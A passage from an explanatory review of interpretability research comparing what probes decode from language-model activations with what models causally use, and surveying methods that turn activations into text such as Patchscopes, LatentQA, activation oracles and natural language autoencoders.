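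But the state might instead hold the first item, in which case the patch would turn the recipient into D A B C, for which the answer is also yes. A different donor, D D F G, separates the hypotheses. Its left pair matches, as the recipient's does, so swapping the comparison should leave the answer at no, while swapping the first item should still change it to yes. Like the test cases on which A and Z differ in the toy network, a donor is useful only if the rival hypotheses predict different outputs.

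Researchers repeat this swap with many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

Good donor sentences are harder to find in natural language because, as Harding points out, two sentences seldom differ in only one property. Even when they do, the researcher has to assume that the model represented the donor correctly. This makes it difficult to test for misrepresentation. A swap shows how the model behaves with the donor's activation, which may differ from how it would behave if it had represented the original sentence correctly.

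### A swap that opens a dormant route

A model may spread one intermediate result over many numbers in an activation, each of which also carries other information. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, in which the researcher rotates the activation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation, while the network's weights stay fixed, until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

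*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can change the output in the expected way without changing anything the model normally uses.

Suppose a network stores a property Z in a number a, which is +1 or −1. A researcher who doesn't know this studies two other numbers, b and d. The number b always equals a, but no later computation uses it. The number d is 0 on every real input, but it can affect the output, which is the sign of a + 2d.

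In one example, a recipient has a = 1, b = 1 and d = 0, and a donor has b = −1 and d = 0. The researcher swaps only the sum b + d, which changes the recipient's sum from 1 to −1 and leaves its difference b − d at 1. So b becomes 0 and d becomes −1. The output is now the sign of 1 − 2, which is negative, just as if Z had changed. The output changed because the swap pushed d to a value that it never otherwise takes, so the result doesn't show that the network keeps Z in the sum.

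In this example, swapping b and d completely would expose the mistake, because they would take the donor's values of −1 and 0 and the output would stay positive. It is a warning sign when a partial swap changes the output but the full swap does not. A trained search can easily find such partial swaps, because it is optimized to change the output in the desired way.

Makelov and colleagues ask for more evidence that a patched subspace is the one the model relies on, without rejecting subspace patching itself. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published a reply to their "illusion" arguments. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper. A subspace may include some directions that later layers ignore and still contain the information the model uses, so finding an idle component is not enough to dismiss a result as an illusion. The stronger objection is that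 the effect of patching depends on a route that is inactive on real inputs.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search uses a linear rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, and a model might store some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues examined what happens when the search can use any reversible transformation.

"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" proves that if activations can be transformed in any way before parts of them are swapped between inputs, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof relies on a few assumptions, most importantly that different inputs always produce different activations and that every possible output can be reached from every layer. Roughly, the transformation can then work like a look-up table. It can recognise from the activations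 which inputs went into a swap, and convert the result into an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The match would be perfect even if the network solved the task in a completely different way.

Powerful transformations have also matched algorithms to models that hadn't learned them in practice. In one task, a model reads that two friends, Juana and Kristi, have found a mango. The next sentence breaks off after "Kristi gave it to", and the model has to continue with "Juana". A hypothetical algorithm for this task checks the order in which the names appear and picks the right one. Sutter and colleagues tested whether Pythia models of several sizes implement this algorithm. With a nonlinear transformation, the interchange accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so the match must have come from training the transformation.

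Interventions that use a trained transformation can have the same problem that control tasks revealed in probes. The outputs change as predicted, but the transformation may be performing the computation that the researcher attributes to the model.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect match exists, but not that a search will find it or that it will hold for new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the transformation on names that were not in its training data, accuracy was low. They also could not match the four-item network to an algorithm that copies the first item, which they attributed to the transformation still being too weak. Testing on new names and on random networks can therefore expose many false matches.

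Restricting the search to linear transformations also helps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues studied, the linear match improved during training at about the same rate as the model's performance, while the most powerful transformation matched almost perfectly from the start. They find this suggestive but can't formally justify preferring linear transformations. The linear match was sometimes more accurate than the model, so even a linear transformation may learn part of the task. A linear search may also miss information that the model stores nonlinearly.

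### Exact interventions

Beckmann and Queloz point out that researchers can intervene on a language model directly and precisely, which they can't do with humans or other animals. A drug spreads through millimetres of brain tissue and an electrode excites whatever lies near it, but in a model, a researcher can change one direction in one activation by a chosen amount and run the same input with and without the change.

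This also makes repair easier to study. A researcher can record every later activation in the altered run, then repeat the run with chosen components held at their values from before the change. If the output changes much more when those components are held fixed, they had been compensating for the change.

Controls are also easy to run. *LEACE* measured the effect of erasing part-of-speech information at every layer on about four million tokens, and drew a new set of random directions for each batch of text as a comparison. To do the same in an animal, a neuroscientist would have to remove one signal from every area of the brain at once, leave the other signals almost unchanged, and then repeat the experiment on the same undamaged animal with thousands of random signals.

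## Do decodability and use come apart in language models?

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found early evidence that information can be decodable from a model's activations without being used. Their probes recovered properties, such as tense, that could not help with the models' task. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. They inferred the lack of use from the design of the data, not from an intervention. Several studies from 2026 both probe a model and intervene on it, so they can compare decodability with use directly.

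### Which bracket closes next?

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with at most about 138,000 parameters on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model must match the most recent bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. After ([{ the top of the stack is {, so the next closing bracket must be }. The string's depth is the number of brackets currently open, here 3.

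A linear probe on the last layer identified the top of the stack every time, even on strings longer or deeper than those used for training. The depth probe was much weaker. Its predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67 on ordinary strings and only 0.18 on longer ones.

The model relied on the top of the stack. When it closed a bracket, the attention head in its second layer put about 98% of its attention on the matching opener. In harder versions of the task, blocking that connection lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4. Removing the decoded depth directions from the residual stream had no effect, even though the depth probe accounted for 71 to 89% of the variation in depth in the harder versions.

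The network may still use the depth it carries, even though the results so far suggest otherwise. Sharma and colleagues measured accuracy only on predicting which type of bracket closes a distant pair, which doesn't require the depth. Depth does matter when a string reaches the maximum depth, because the next bracket must then be a closing one. A fairer test would check whether the model still predicts a closing bracket there after the removal.

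The comparison also uses two different interventions. When the researchers removed the top-of-stack direction from the residual stream, as they had done for depth, the effect was again far smaller than that of blocking the connection. That test alone would suggest that the model hardly uses the top of the stack either. But when they removed probe-aligned directions from the vectors that determine where the head attends, attention to the correct opener fell by 78 to 89 points. The decoded directions may therefore help the model find the opener, even though removing them from the residual stream has little effect.

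### Inside a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues found that a single truth probe's direction combines features the model uses with features it doesn't. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, in this case from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each one lined up with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

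Removing the probe's whole direction flipped the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, so the direction does affect the model's answers. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 12.1%. Removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe flipped only about 7%, although it shifted the probe's output more than three times as much.

Alignment with the probe is a poor guide to a feature's effect because it ignores how strongly the feature fires. A feature can point in exactly the same direction as the probe and still be inactive on almost every input. Removing 16 features chosen by both alignment and activity flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction. The probe had found something the model uses, but its weights alone did not show which features mattered.

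The flips also don't show whether the features carry the truth of the statement or just a tendency to answer "True". In one test, removing the features shared by both lists changed the model's answer from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" only 4 times, and its accuracy fell.

### Decodable everywhere, effective in a few layers

Probes and interventions can also succeed in different places. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both images and text. They took the difference between each model's average text vector and average image vector, and removed that direction while the model answered text-only questions.

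In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on navigation questions, which ask whether a list of steps leads back to the start. Accuracy on logic questions rose by 5.6 points. Removing the direction also did substantial damage at layers 6 and 7, but none at layer 20. Yet a probe on the full activation distinguished navigation questions from logic questions perfectly at all 32 layers.

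That probe is a weak comparison because it only has to detect words such as "left" in one kind of question and "True" in the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained probes on navigation questions alone. At layer 5, these probes predicted whether the route ended ahead of or behind the start with 81% accuracy when both outcomes are weighted equally.

The large drop in accuracy after the intervention is hard to interpret. The navigation questions have two possible answers, so a model with no information about the route could score about 50% by guessing. Chameleon-7B was already below that at 42%, and removing the direction lowered its accuracy to about 14%. The removal must have done something besides erase spatial information, and may have disrupted how the model answers this kind of question.

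BAGEL, another model in the study, has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. A probe restricted to the understanding pathway's direction distinguished the two kinds of question 73% of the time at layer 27, significantly better than probes on random directions. Removing that direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning. Removing 16 related directions lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks, but by 32.3 points on control tasks. The model may not use the spatial information, or that information may share directions with abilities required for every task.

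### Right answers on trials the model got wrong

If a model answers incorrectly while a probe finds the correct answer in its activations, the model seems to have contained the information without using it. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, call such failures procedural hallucinations.

In one task, a prompt assigns "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with 256 tokens of filler after each, and the model has to give the value of the first key. Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly on 20% of trials. On most of the others, it gave a wrong word from a set of about 50 candidates. On those trials, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right word 74% of the time, compared with a chance rate of 2%. This was the best result of four settings. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy was 39%. In a harder task, where the prompt keeps reassigning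 the same key, it was 35% and 12% at the two filler lengths.

Karim and colleagues describe the answer as present but not used. When they restated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, the model went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400, even with 1,024 tokens of filler. The model can therefore answer when the information is nearby, but since the restatements supply that information again, the result doesn't show that the model had it in a usable form before.

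Chance is also a low baseline, because the prompt assigns only two values. A probe that could tell which words had been assigned, but not to which key, could still be right half the time by guessing between them.

In *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), each prompt paired eight nouns with eight task words, added 64 random tokens and asked for the task of one noun. Guessing among the eight task words would be right 12.5% of the time. On trials the model got wrong, the probes beat this baseline by an average of 19.6 percentage points across 14 models. When the researchers kept the list the same and asked about a different noun, the probes' predictions tended to change with the question. The probes must therefore have decoded something about the pairing, because the words in the list and their order had not changed.

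They then tried to repair the errors by steering the activation from the model's answer towards the probe's whenever the two answers disagreed. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 16.8 points on average. Steering by the same amount in a random direction repaired only 2 to 18% of errors, depending on the model.

The successful repairs show that the probe was often right and that changing the activation at that point can change the output. They are weaker evidence about what the model had been doing, because steering a model towards an answer can make it give that answer whether or not it had worked it out.

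### A counterexample with two scores

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, warn against concluding from error trials that a model lost or ignored the correct answer. A probe uses a whole activation, while the usual comparison uses only the model's top answer. The model scores every candidate before choosing one, and the full set of scores may still contain information about the correct answer.

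They give an example with two possible answers, 0 and 1, each correct half the time. The model's final state is simply the correct answer, Z. The score for answer 0 is always 0, and the score for answer 1 is Z − 2:

| Correct answer | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Top answer | Probability of answering 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 27% |

The model's top answer is always 0, so it is wrong whenever the correct answer is 1. A probe on the final state gives the correct answer in all of those cases. But the scores also preserve this information, since the second score is −1 when the correct answer is 1 and −2 when it is 0.

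The last column, calculated with the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, shows that the information affects the model's output, but not enough to change its top answer. If the model samples its answer from these probabilities, it answers 1 more than twice as often when 1 is correct as when it isn't.

Karim and colleagues argue formally that a model is "provably failing to use available information" if a probe's output carries more information about the correct answer than the model's own output does. Here, the model's "output" means its top choice among the candidates. In the example, the probe carries 1 bit about the correct answer and the top choice carries none, so the model would count as failing even though its scores carry the full bit.

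Their 74% result has the same weakness. The probe read the final layer, after which the model only rescales the activation and converts it into scores. In Qwen2.5-3B, this step turns about 2,000 numbers into about 150,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, so the scores would normally preserve nearly everything the probe could read. The result does show that the model's top answer was wrong when a more accurate answer could have been read from the same activation.

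Ravulapalli and Chadha tested directly for a loss of information, using one decoder on the final state of Pythia-1.4B and another on the scores of 25 candidate words. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, the decoder on the state was right 14% of the time and the decoder on the scores 18%, and their prediction losses were almost the same. These results show no sign of lost information, but both decoders did about as well as guessing among the six words in the prompt, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Six models that tracked a variable through a Python program provide better support for the caution. When they predicted the wrong value, a probe could often recover the right one, but it never did better than the model's own scores.

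### Do models become readable before they become steerable?

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked how readability and steerability develop during training in six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints and on four kinds of task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, probes scored at least 0.99 at the first checkpoint, 1,000 steps into a training run of 143,000. The models' own outputs improved much later. On the same scale, the largest model's outputs rose from 0.52 at the first checkpoint to 0.91 at the last.

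Steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, compared with steering in random directions. In four others, it pushed the output the wrong way. The one clear success was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. In 48 tests, chance should produce about one success that passes the study's threshold. Representations never became reliably causal in these experiments, although the paper's subtitle says that they become readable before they become causal.

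The early readability may not show that the models had already learned to compute what the probes read. A network with random weights can pass on a great deal of information from its input, and the study did not include an untrained checkpoint for comparison.

The steering results may depend on the size of the changes. Xun reports the main results for a vector of length 1, which is small compared with a typical activation, and says that other strengths also had no effect. Ravulapalli and Chadha used vectors half as long as the activation itself, and they repaired many of the Pythia models' errors on the noun-and-task problem. Their results for Pythia-1.4B show how many errors they repaired by steering in three directions:

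| Training step | Errors | Towards the correct answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

By step 8,000, steering towards the correct answer repaired 80% of errors, but steering towards the probe's answer repaired only 19%. The model was already steerable, but the probe was probably still too inaccurate to show which way to steer. Xun found the opposite order, so readability does not always come before steerability, though both results could be right because the tasks differ.

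### When decoding and use coincide

The best-known case in which a model uses the information that can be decoded from it involves the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. A nonlinear probe could still read the contents of the board from the activations, with an error rate below 2% on the best layer.

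They then changed the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predicted moves changed to match the legal moves on the altered board, even when that board could never arise in a real game. That makes it unlikely that the model was recalling games from its training data.

In these experiments, linear probes got more than a fifth of the squares wrong. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) showed that the labels caused these errors. The probes were trained to classify discs as black or white, but the model mainly tracks which discs belong to the player about to move. A black disc belongs to that player on one turn and to the opponent on the next, so a single weighted sum of the activations cannot give its colour on every turn. Linear probes trained on the labels "mine" and "theirs" were highly accurate, and adding the corresponding directions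 to the activations changed the predicted moves.

A later paper, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), argued that the model computes the board state by combining many narrow rules, each of which covers certain patterns of moves. The model can use the board state even if it doesn't compute it with a compact version of the rules of Othello.

The Othello model also uses information that a probe can have trouble finding. A researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white pieces might have concluded that the model represented the board poorly.

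*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared a nonlinear probe with the model's own output map applied to intermediate activations, and found that each sometimes succeeded at earlier layers than the other. In Gemma-2-2B, the probe detected sequences at layer 1, while the output map could not read them until layer 19. For word transformations and analogies, the output map succeeded at earlier layers than the probe. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the model can't read the information.

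Zhang and colleagues offer another, less convincing example. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the text–image direction from the early layers cut accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 81% to 53%, but left accuracy on logic questions about the same. At layer 8, that direction distinguished navigation questions from logic questions only 54% of the time, while random directions averaged 82.5%. So the model uses a direction that distinguishes these two kinds of question poorly. But removing the direction hardly affected navigation questions in this model, so there is little reason to expect the direction to identify them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the information the direction does carry is hard to decode.

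### What predicts agreement?

Decodability and use seem most likely to agree when the model can't produce the measured output without the decoded property. Legal moves in Othello depend on the board, and the right closing bracket depends on the most recent unclosed one. Sharma and colleagues trained small models to match a verb to its subject in simple English sentences. Probes recovered whether the subject was singular or plural at least 99% of the time, and in three of four models, blocking the connection from the subject to the verb reduced accuracy to chance.

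The choice of which output to measure matters just as much. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied models that mention several candidate answers in their written reasoning before settling on one. Replacing the activation just before one mention with the activation from before a mention of another candidate often changed which candidate the model named next. It changed the final answer in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when the researchers changed nothing. Whether the activation seems decisive or irrelevant therefore depends on which of these outputs researchers measure. The paper treats this test as exploratory and notes that one would expect an activation just before a word to contain whatever the model needs to produce that word.

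Steering towards the known correct answer can also test whether changing a given layer affects the answer. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Ravulapalli and colleagues repaired only 18% of errors that way, and steering towards the probe's answer raised accuracy by just 4 points. When steering towards the correct answer repairs so few errors, a failed repair provides little evidence about the probe.

The share of an activation that lies along a direction is a poor guide to how much the model uses that direction. In Chameleon-7B, Zhang and colleagues found that the text–image direction accounted for about 0.14% of the activation's squared length at layer 5, after they subtracted the average activation. Removing that direction still had a large effect.

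### How far do the small models carry?

The bracket models are small enough to study in detail, but the mechanism still varied among them. One model that started from different random weights matched brackets with its first layer instead of its second. Blocking the usual second-layer connection in such a model might suggest that it did not use the top of the stack.

Larger models vary in similar ways. In Chameleon-30B, the kind of direction that worked in Chameleon-7B had no effect. Zhang and colleagues then recomputed the direction by passing images through the model in the normal way. Removing this new direction harmed spatial reasoning, but in the middle and final layers instead of the early ones. Ravulapalli and colleagues also repeated their repairs at a fixed layer in four non-Pythia models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, and corrected at most 19% of errors.

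The small models therefore show that a network can carry information without using it for a particular output, but they can't show how common this is in larger models or which layers to examine. Ravulapalli and colleagues found that, among the models with enough errors to measure, those that did better on the task had more decodable errors. Their largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, got only about 4 of 200 test questions wrong, too few to show whether the trend continues.

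## How are activations turned into sentences?

Each probe in these studies could test for only one property, chosen in advance. A verbalizer can describe an activation in any words, so it may mention a property that nobody thought to test for. But a verbalizer is a language model, so it writes fluent sentences whether or not the activation supports them. How far to trust those sentences depends largely on what the verbalizer's training rewarded.

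The main methods all give the activation to the verbalizer as if it were a word. Researchers put a placeholder in the verbalizer's prompt, insert the target model's activation there, and let the verbalizer write what comes next.

### Patching without training

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) and SelfIE (Chen et al., 2024) use a copy of the target model as the verbalizer. For example, a researcher might run the target model on an article, save the activation at the last token, and give the copy the prompt "The topic of ? is", with the activation in place of the question mark. If the copy continues with "marine biology", the researcher takes that as a readout of the activation.

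One argument for this method is that the target model's own weights read the activation. Unlike a trained probe, which may extract information that the model could not, an unmodified copy is limited to what those weights can extract. Pimentel and colleagues gave their probe the form of an attention head for a similar reason. Still, the copy reads the activation in a different prompt and often at a different depth, so its success doesn't show that the original run read the same information.

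The difference in depth also makes the method unreliable, because a model's first layers normally receive vectors for single tokens, and activations from the middle of the network are distributed differently. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) describes the untrained methods as often brittle for this reason.

Another problem is that the copy will name some topic whatever the researcher inserts, because the prompt calls for one. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) controlled for this by running the same prompt without the patch and comparing the outputs. Its patching baseline, used for comparison with its own method, averaged a document's activations at one layer and inserted the result into a fixed slot. The patched outputs retained only a weak signal about which document the activations came from.

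Untrained patching does not train the copy of the model to describe activations correctly, so any evidence that its readouts are accurate has to come from tests like this one.

### Learning from questions and answers

Pan and colleagues trained the verbalizer to handle activations. They call the task of answering open-ended questions about activations LatentQA, and their training method Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). It needs many activations paired with questions and correct answers, which they produced as follows:

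1. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote an instruction, such as to behave like a pirate, and expanded it into a dialogue. It also wrote questions and answers about the result. To "What is the model's goal?", the answer might be "To sail the Seven Seas."
2. The target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, read the instruction followed by an ordinary request, such as a question about the colour of the sky. The researchers recorded its activations at layer 15.
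3. They inserted these activations at the input of a copy of the model, followed by the question. They then adjusted the copy's weights to make the answer more probable.

The final dataset had 16,732 examples, built from goals, personas and pieces of information that the model received in its prompt. The loss for each example is −log p(answer | activations, question), so training rewards the verbalizer for giving o1-preview's answer.

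Training made a large difference. In one test, the target model played a famous person or fictional character, and the verbalizer had to identify the role from activations on the user's messages. The trained verbalizer was correct about 76 percentage points more often than SelfIE. But the method may be hard to reuse. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* reports a failed attempt to reproduce it from the released code and checkpoint for use as a second baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists generalising beyond the training data as one of the method's difficulties.

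The answers describe the prompt rather than the target model's computation, because o1-preview wrote them from text, without access to activations. If the target model ignores an instruction to talk like a pirate and answers in its usual style, the label still describes a pirate, and training still rewards the verbalizer for describing one. The abstract of *LatentQA* accordingly calls the data "pseudo-labeled".

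Pan and colleagues found that the target model sometimes failed to follow the instructions, so they made the instructions more emphatic and had a more capable model write some of the dialogues, including the replies. In those dialogues the label fits the reply better, but the target model only read the reply. The label may therefore describe the text accurately without describing anything the target model would have done.

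The activation at the word "pirate" contains that word in an easily readable form, so a verbalizer could learn to copy it. To discourage this, they withheld the activations on the instruction in part of the training data and supplied only those on the request that followed. These later activations can reveal the pirate only because the target model's attention heads carried the information forward. A correct answer therefore shows that the target model moved the information to a later position, but it doesn't show that the model used it.

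Later work has kept the same standard of correctness. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) aims to reduce false claims in readouts, and it also has a language model write questions and answers about a source text. The instructions require that the answers "be supported only by the supplied text", but the paper does not separately check this. These questions and answers teach a verbalizer not to invent details about the input, but they can't teach it which parts of the input mattered to the target model.

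### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a verbalizer that could answer almost any question about almost any activation, including kinds it had not met in training. They trained on about a million examples of three tasks:

- **Questions about instructions.** These come from Pan and colleagues' dataset.
- **Classification.** The researchers turned seven existing datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive or whether a statement is true.
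- **Recovering the surrounding text.** The oracle receives the activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This needs no labels, so any text will do.

The oracle's prompt gives the layer the activations came from, a placeholder for each one, and the question. Karvonen and colleagues add the activation to the vector already at the placeholder instead of replacing it. If h is that vector and v is the activation, the new vector is

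h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. With h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). An activation of (0, 2) would give exactly the same result. The formula keeps the direction of the activation and discards its length, so the oracle can't report anything that the target model encodes only in the length.

The right answer in each task comes from the text or from a dataset. Even when the oracle predicts the tokens that follow, the right answer is what the document's author wrote, whether or not the target model predicted it. Similarly, if the oracle is asked whether a false statement is true, training rewards it for answering "no" even when the target model treats the statement as true. That answer is correct about the statement but wrong about the target model's assessment of it. The oracle could produce it by recovering the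 statement from the activation and judging it with its own knowledge.

Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the work that oracles may be "too expressive" in this way. In its example, a target model has registered several facts about a user but has not concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might put the facts together itself and answer "Irish". Goedecke's German-speaking mind-reader had the same advantage over the person whose brain was being read.

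An oracle can be right about things it wasn't trained to report. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles without any activations from fine-tuned models, yet the oracles could recover some facts that fine-tuning had put into a model and that didn't appear in the model's input. Training on more tasks also helped, and the full mixture gave the best score in ten of twelve combinations of model and evaluation. But accuracy on the training tasks doesn't show that an oracle is right about anything else, so its other answers need separate tests.

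The training task can also affect the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles first to reproduce up to 50 tokens of preceding text and then to answer questions. After two or three million examples of the first task, the oracles sometimes ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text instead. Simple changes to the wording of a question also shifted scores by about 10% in either direction.

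### Natural language autoencoders

Both kinds of question-answering method need someone to know the right answer in advance. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this by using the activation itself as the standard. The verbalizer describes an activation h in a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, a second language model, receives only the text and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ. Training reduces the average squared error between them:

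L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbalizer is a copy of the target model. It always gets the same prompt, a request for four or five snippets that describe the vector, with no question about any particular property. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from, with a trained linear step that converts its last activation into ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to the same length, so NLAs also lose whatever the length encodes.

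The size of the error is hard to interpret by itself, so they report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

In Case 1 of the toy network, the activation is (a, b), where a and b are each +1 and −1 equally often. The average activation is therefore (0, 0), and every activation has a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2 from it. Suppose the verbalizer's text always gives b correctly and omits a. The reconstructor's best guess is (0, b), which is off by 1 in the first number and exact in the second. The average squared error is 1, so FVE = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

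Training on this error from the start doesn't work well, because a plain copy of the target model has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut off texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one. They then train the verbalizer to write the summary from the target model's activation at the last token, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

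The prompt for the summaries tells Claude to list the features that a language model would use to predict the next words, and to concentrate on what it must be "thinking about" where the text stops. When one text about Korean history broke off in the middle of the word "Joseon", Claude noted in its summary that the name had to be completed first. Claude had only the text, so the summaries are one model's guesses about another model's processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer therefore learns to write as if it were reporting a model's expectations before anyone has tested whether it can.

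In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that led to the smallest errors, while also improving the reconstructor on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style it started with.

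The starting style and the penalty keep the text readable. The error doesn't depend on readability, and in some early runs without the supervised start, the text became garbled while FVE rose. With both safeguards, the NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the steps by the same factor. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

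This objective rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, so an NLA can score well even when its text contains false claims. NLAs have two advantages over question answering. Researchers can train them on any text, since they don't need to know what an activation contains. The verbalizer also gets no hint about what the researcher suspects, whereas an oracle asked whether the target model has inferred that a user is Russian can guess from the question. Researchers can also edit a description, use the reconstructor to turn it back into an activation, and use the difference for steering.

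Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Chalnev independently developed a similar method, called cycle-consistent activation oracles. Chalnev first trained a verbalizer for Qwen3-8B to answer questions and predict nearby tokens, then trained it to write descriptions from which a second model could closely rebuild the activation's direction. The descriptions were often plausible, but Chalnev concluded that they were mostly guesses about the surrounding text. For a word problem in which Alice gave apples to Bob, the verbalizer described Sarah giving away marbles.

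The descriptions were still specific. When Chalnev turned them back into activations, the closest match among 1,000 candidates was correct 95.7% of the time. Describing the context works well under this objective because the model that rebuilds the activation is a modified copy of the target model, and text resembling the original input tends to put it in a similar state. Chalnev suspected that the verbalizer's starting point also matters, and that one that begins by guessing the text will get better at guessing it. If so, NLAs that start from summaries may differ in style partly because of that starting point.

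### What the training signals leave out

The methods differ in what they reward, but each standard of success stops at the activation or at the text around it:

| Method | Input | Training signal | Is there a question? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | An activation in a prompt | None | Only what the prompt implies | Nothing built in |
| LatentQA | Activations and a question | Probability of an answer written by another model | Yes | Matching that answer |
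| Activation oracles | Activations, their layer and a question | Probability of the answer, label or nearby text | Yes | Matching the answer, label or text |
| NLAs | One activation in a fixed prompt | Error of the rebuilt activation, plus a penalty for drifting | No | Rebuilding the activation |

None of these signals changes if the target model's later layers ignore the activation. In Case 1 of the toy network, the output depends only on a. A description that gave only b had an FVE of 0.5, and one that gave only a would score the same. If b were three times as large (+3 or −3), the squared distance from the average would be 1 + 9 = 10. Describing only b would then score 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, and describing only a would score 1 − 9/10 = 0.1. Training would favour describing b, although b would still have no effect on the network's output.

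Conversely, the text–image direction that Zhang and colleagues removed from Chameleon-7B had a large effect but made up only about 0.14% of the activation's squared length. An NLA that rebuilt everything except that direction would lose only about 0.0014 of FVE, so training would barely reward it for mentioning that direction.

LatentQA comes closest to an exception, because Pan and colleagues wanted the verbalizer to predict the target model's later behaviour. When the target model followed the instruction, the label describes its behaviour. But an activation can predict behaviour well without contributing much to it, as neural activity in LIP seemed to do in Katz and colleagues' monkeys.

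A readout can take later layers into account. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's interpretability team introduced in 2026, does this using gradients, which measure how much the values in later layers change when each number in an activation changes slightly. Averaging the gradients over many positions gives a linear map that converts an activation into a list of tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that computes separate averages for groups of similar activations. In their early tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning. However, the lens gives single tokens, not sentences, and because it relies on averages, it may not describe how the model responded to an activation in a particular run.

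Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using later layers when training verbalizers. For instance, a verbalizer could learn to predict the results of patching experiments, with reconstruction as only one of several objectives. The correct answers would then come from interventions on the target model, so a verbalizer that confused information the model doesn't use with information it does would make measurable errors.

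### Monitoring with readouts

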